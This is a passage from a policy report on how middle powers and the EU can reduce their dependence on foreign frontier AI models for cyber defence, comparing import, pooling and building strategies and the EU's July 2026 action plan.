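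Export licences may become easier to obtain. Under the American AI Exports Program, consortia can receive financing support and preferential export licensing, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. GPPi cautions that nobody yet knows what form the programme will take. A customer should also check that a data centre deal doesn't tie it to one company's models.

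Leicht separates three risks that importers often confuse, and each needs a different remedy.

| Risk | What happens | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | The vendor raises prices or offers a weaker version | A harness and data centres that work with several vendors |
| Squeezed supply | The vendor gives scarce computing power to customers it values more | Suppliers in several countries, and some domestic computing |
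| Cut-off | The vendor or its government ends access | Secure domestic sites for national security work, and a weaker model held by a close ally |

A contract helps most with the first risk, because it can cap prices, reserve computing capacity and require the vendor to hand over logs in a usable format. It is less reliable against a squeeze because, as Leicht notes, a supplier can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. It gives almost no protection against an export control. A promise of 90 days' notice would not have helped in June, when Anthropic had to obey the US government's letter at once.

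Even then, a contractual right to automatic service from the vendor's previous model would have helped, since Anthropic's older models stayed available. Gupta finds that middle powers often adopt foreign AI for military use without adequate protection against its withdrawal.

Only an agreement between governments can deal with a government's decision to cut off access. Chatham House recommends that countries allied with a superpower negotiate access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. According to the United States Studies Centre, Britain has reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries that would get future models. Such a list could have spared Britain from losing access in June, if Anthropic could check who its users were.

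Leicht thinks a deliberate cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time, which should deter the country from imposing one. That risk may deter a long cut-off aimed at allies, but it did not prevent the shorter one in June.

### Buying and training together

Countries could get better terms by negotiating as a bloc. Chatham House thinks their interests overlap with those of AI companies, because the companies want trusted customers and both sides want to avoid a failure that spreads across the whole system. Brookings notes that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 13.6% of the EU's output. This figure overstates their bargaining power over AI vendors, since defensive agents account for a tiny part of it. A vendor that is short of chips may also not want a large new customer.

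Joint buying could also leave every member with the same agent and its blind spots. The members could avoid this by negotiating with several vendors and letting each country choose. A harder problem is that a country with good private access, such as Britain, has little reason to wait for the others.

Training a model together is slower still. Brookings proposes a version it calls "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool what needs scale, including large training runs, computing centres, testing and some data. Each country would build its own applications on top and decide how to use them. Members would receive rights in proportion to their contributions, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single country could block them.

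Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own funding and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Computing power is another obstacle. Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing capacity as the United States, according to Uppsala University (2026). Newer methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but they only combine the chips Europe already has, and nobody has shown that they work for the largest models. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings would use as a starting point, plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. It expects its first major model around the 2028 financial year, so hospitals won't be able to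 use it for cyber defence in 2027.

### The EU's action plan of July 2026

The EU has proposed parts of nearly all these arrangements. Henna Virkkunen presented the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the US government withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models. The plan contains nine key actions.

| Action | Responsible | Due |
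|---|---|---|
| Set up an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cyber risks | Commission | 2027 |
| Write a blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Commission, ENISA | Late 2026 |
| Build a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | ENISA, the Commission's research centre | Late 2026 |
| Publish guidance on AI threats and on using AI safely | ENISA | From mid-2026 |
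| Update the handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA, industry | From mid-2026 |
| Start a pilot campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA and partners | Late 2026 |
| Hold a competition to develop AI that helps with repair | Commission | Late 2026 |
| Open public computing centres to AI models for cyber defence | Commission, member states | No date |
| Develop training for security staff | Commission, member states, industry | Late 2026 |

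The access blueprint is the Commission's response to the scramble for access to Mythos. It will give AI companies criteria for deciding which European ministries, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers should get restricted models, and under what security conditions. The Commission also wants companies to give early warning of new access schemes. The blueprint should set out what EU bodies will do if a vendor or foreign government withdraws a model.

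AI companies will be free to ignore the blueprint, because it creates no new duties for them. Since August, the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order dangerous models off the market. It can't use those powers to make a company supply a model, and they may even discourage companies from giving early access. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to let Britain's AISI test their models, because AISI is not a regulator.

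The testing platform has a similar weakness. Organisations will be able to try models on simulated power stations or hospitals without endangering real ones, but they must bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. A small hospital that Anthropic has refused access to Mythos will therefore be unable to test it on the platform.

Opening public computing centres is probably the most useful of the nine actions for a fallback, because the centres could run open-weight models for governments throughout Europe during a cut-off. It is also the only action without a date. On 30 July, the Commission invited bids for up to seven larger centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings doesn't expect the first of these to open until about mid-2028.

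EU funding for cyber defence is small compared with the estimated cost of frontier AI. The Commission counts €200 million for European cyber-defence research and development by the end of the EU's current long-term budget in 2027. Cyber and AI companies can also compete for part of a €100 million investment in defence technology. The Commission estimates that frontier AI would need "hundreds of billions" of euros, mostly from private investors. Even if the total were only €200 billion, the research money would cover 0.1% of it.

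Bertuzzi describes the plan as mostly recommendations, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* notes that the Commission proposed no new legislation. The criticism is fair about access, but the plan is stronger on fixing flaws, which the Commission recognises is falling behind finding them. Under the open-source campaign, governments and companies will lend staff, models and tools to the volunteers and small teams who maintain critical software. According to Aspen Digital, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough.

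### How the four proposals differ

Leicht, Brookings, Chatham House and Tuncdogan all reject complete self-sufficiency. They differ over what a country should do with limited money.

| Proposal | What to own or share | What to buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's layered imports | A national harness, some secure computing, a reserve model shared with allies | Frontier models from several suppliers | Depends on American willingness to sell |
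| Brookings' modular sovereignty | National applications, and shared training and computing | Chips, and any outside model that is safe and cheap to adapt | Costs hundreds of billions of dollars and takes years |
| Chatham House's coordination | Shared warnings, joint response teams, channels for crisis talks | Access that countries negotiate as a bloc | Doesn't supply a model if negotiations fail |
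| Tuncdogan's model-agnostic platform | A national harness, and local models for secret work | The best proprietary models for everything else | Needs staff who can sort and test the work |

Leicht and Tuncdogan mostly discuss how to use other people's models, so their proposals fit together well. Chatham House's proposal would add help from allies at little cost. In a commentary on 3 June, nine days before Washington cut off its allies, Chatham House also warned that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

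The main disagreement is between Leicht and Brookings. Leicht expects countries that try to reach the frontier to waste money they should spend on imports and bargaining power. Brookings wants a large common project, but mainly for robots and industrial machinery, where it thinks American companies are less dominant. Its argument is therefore weaker for defensive agents, which depend on the general-purpose models that Americans build best. The Commission's position is closer to building. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* says that frontier models are costly but that going without them will cost Europe more, though it gives no figures for that comparison.

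### A possible political price

Some of these arrangements might annoy Washington. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department told 35 countries that they could not combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The recipients had all signed an American statement on AI in June. According to TechCentral, which carried the story, Pax Silica's members can share in investment opportunities, which an excluded country would lose.

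The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. But the draft doesn't mention China, and Brookings worries that the wording could also cover an independent project by Europe, Japan and South Korea.

That reading is possible but goes beyond the evidence. The American official who explained the draft to Reuters talked only about choosing between Washington and Beijing. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The threat also seems to have had little effect in Central Asia. *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, from bne IntelliNews, describes Kazakh and Uzbek officials as disinclined to comply.

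In a cable dated 18 February, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws restricting how technology companies handle citizens' data, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. American diplomats might also oppose a law requiring defensive agents to keep all data in the country.

The risk of provoking Washington varies with the arrangement. A national harness that runs American models earns money for American vendors. A jointly trained rival is more provocative, and Brookings expects that Washington could respond with conditions on chip licences, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties. A fallback based on a Chinese model falls in between, and countries could reduce the risk by explaining that the fallback is for emergencies.

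### When building beats buying

Some invented figures illustrate when a country is better off with a weaker agent of its own than with a vendor's. Suppose cyberattacks would do 100 units of harm a year to a country with no agent. A vendor's frontier agent cuts this to 40, and a home-built agent cuts it to 55. Building therefore leaves the country with 15 more units of harm a year as long as the vendor doesn't fail.

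Relying on the vendor costs nothing extra until a cut-off, when the yearly rate of harm rises by 60, from 40 to 100. If the cut-off lasts for a share *s* of the year, and those days are *d* times as dangerous as an average day, the extra harm is 60 × *s* × *d*. The two options are equal when this reaches 15, at *s* × *d* = 0.25.

An 18-day cut-off, like the one in June 2026, lasts 0.049 of a year. Building is then the better choice only if those days are about five times as dangerous as an average day (0.25 ÷ 0.049).

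A country that buys from a vendor can also keep a fallback agent. If the fallback is as good as the home-built agent, harm during a cut-off runs at 55, so the 60 in the formula falls to 15.

| Cut-off (invented figures) | Extra harm with vendor only | With vendor and fallback, before upkeep | With home-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days of average danger | 3.0 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 18 days, five times as dangerous | 14.8 | 3.7 | 15 |
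| 18 days, ten times as dangerous | 29.6 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Six months of average danger | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |

In the first row, the fallback prevents about 2.2 units of harm, so it is worth having if a year's upkeep costs less than that. If such a cut-off happened only once every three years, the limit would be about 0.7 units a year. A government that expects its enemies to exploit the gap could justify spending much more.

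The assumption about danger is the easiest to challenge, because a hostile state could learn of a cut-off from the news and save its best attack for the week when a country's agents were offline. Five times the average danger is quite plausible in a military crisis, so a country with no fallback shouldn't rely much on the first row. If the cut-off lasted more than about three months, building would also beat relying on a vendor alone, even if those days were no more dangerous than usual.

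The result also depends on how good the home-built agent is. If it reduced harm to 45, building would lead to only 5 units more harm than relying on the vendor, and an 18-day cut-off would justify building if danger during the cut-off reached 1.7 times the average. But using the vendor with an equally good fallback would still be better, so the home-built agent has to be clearly better than the fallback to justify building. If harm were 45 with the home-built agent and 70 with the fallback, building would become the better choice when danger during an 18-day cut-off reached about 3.4 times the average, before counting upkeep. So far no middle power has trained a model better than the best open-weight ones.

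An untested fallback may not work at all, which would bring the 60 back. The calculation also leaves out the price of training a model, which favours buying, and failures of the home-built agent.

Slow patching would narrow the gap between agents. If a country patched so slowly that a frontier agent reduced harm only to 52, building its own agent would leave just 3 more units of harm and would be much easier to justify. But an open-weight model might then do nearly as well for far less money, and hiring people to install patches would probably help more than either.

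### Which arrangement suits which task

For some tasks the choice of model hardly matters. ENISA cites research finding that in 75% of breaches, the logs should have revealed the intruder, but the signs were scattered across different tools. A harness that brought those logs together would help with almost any competent model. ENISA also thinks the committees that approve changes to live systems are now too slow to keep up with repairs. One company told ENISA that it recorded nearly 500 flaws in the first quarter of 2026, then about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools.

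For other tasks, secrecy or a few months' lead matters more. The matches below follow from the evidence on each task, but a country with unusually good access or unusually sensitive networks might choose differently.

| Defensive task | Suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in public code | Best vendor models, run through a national harness | A few months' lead matters, several models find more flaws, and the code isn't secret |
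| Finding flaws in secret code | Open-weight model on government computers, or an isolated vendor copy if Washington permits one | A foreign company shouldn't hold the code or a list of its unfixed flaws |
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | Vendor model under trusted access, with the open-weight fallback for secret targets | Weaker models often fail at long attacks, and vendors can see what their customers test |
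| Sorting alarms and checking for known flaws | Open-weight model at home | The work is routine and constant, so low cost matters more than the highest ability |
| Watching live networks and containing intruders | National harness with a local model always ready to take over | An interruption here is the most dangerous, and the network's owner must control what the agent may do |
| Writing and testing patches | Any capable model, with jointly funded help for maintainers | Checking and approval take longer than writing the code |
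| Learning about attacks abroad | Several vendors' services, plus warnings from allies | A national agency sees too few networks by itself |
| Testing models before use | Shared methods and joint test centres, with national tests of each finished agent | Good testers are scarce, but each country's harness changes how a model behaves |
| Preparing for the end of free models | A small training team, shared with allies where possible | It keeps the option of building without the cost of a frontier model |
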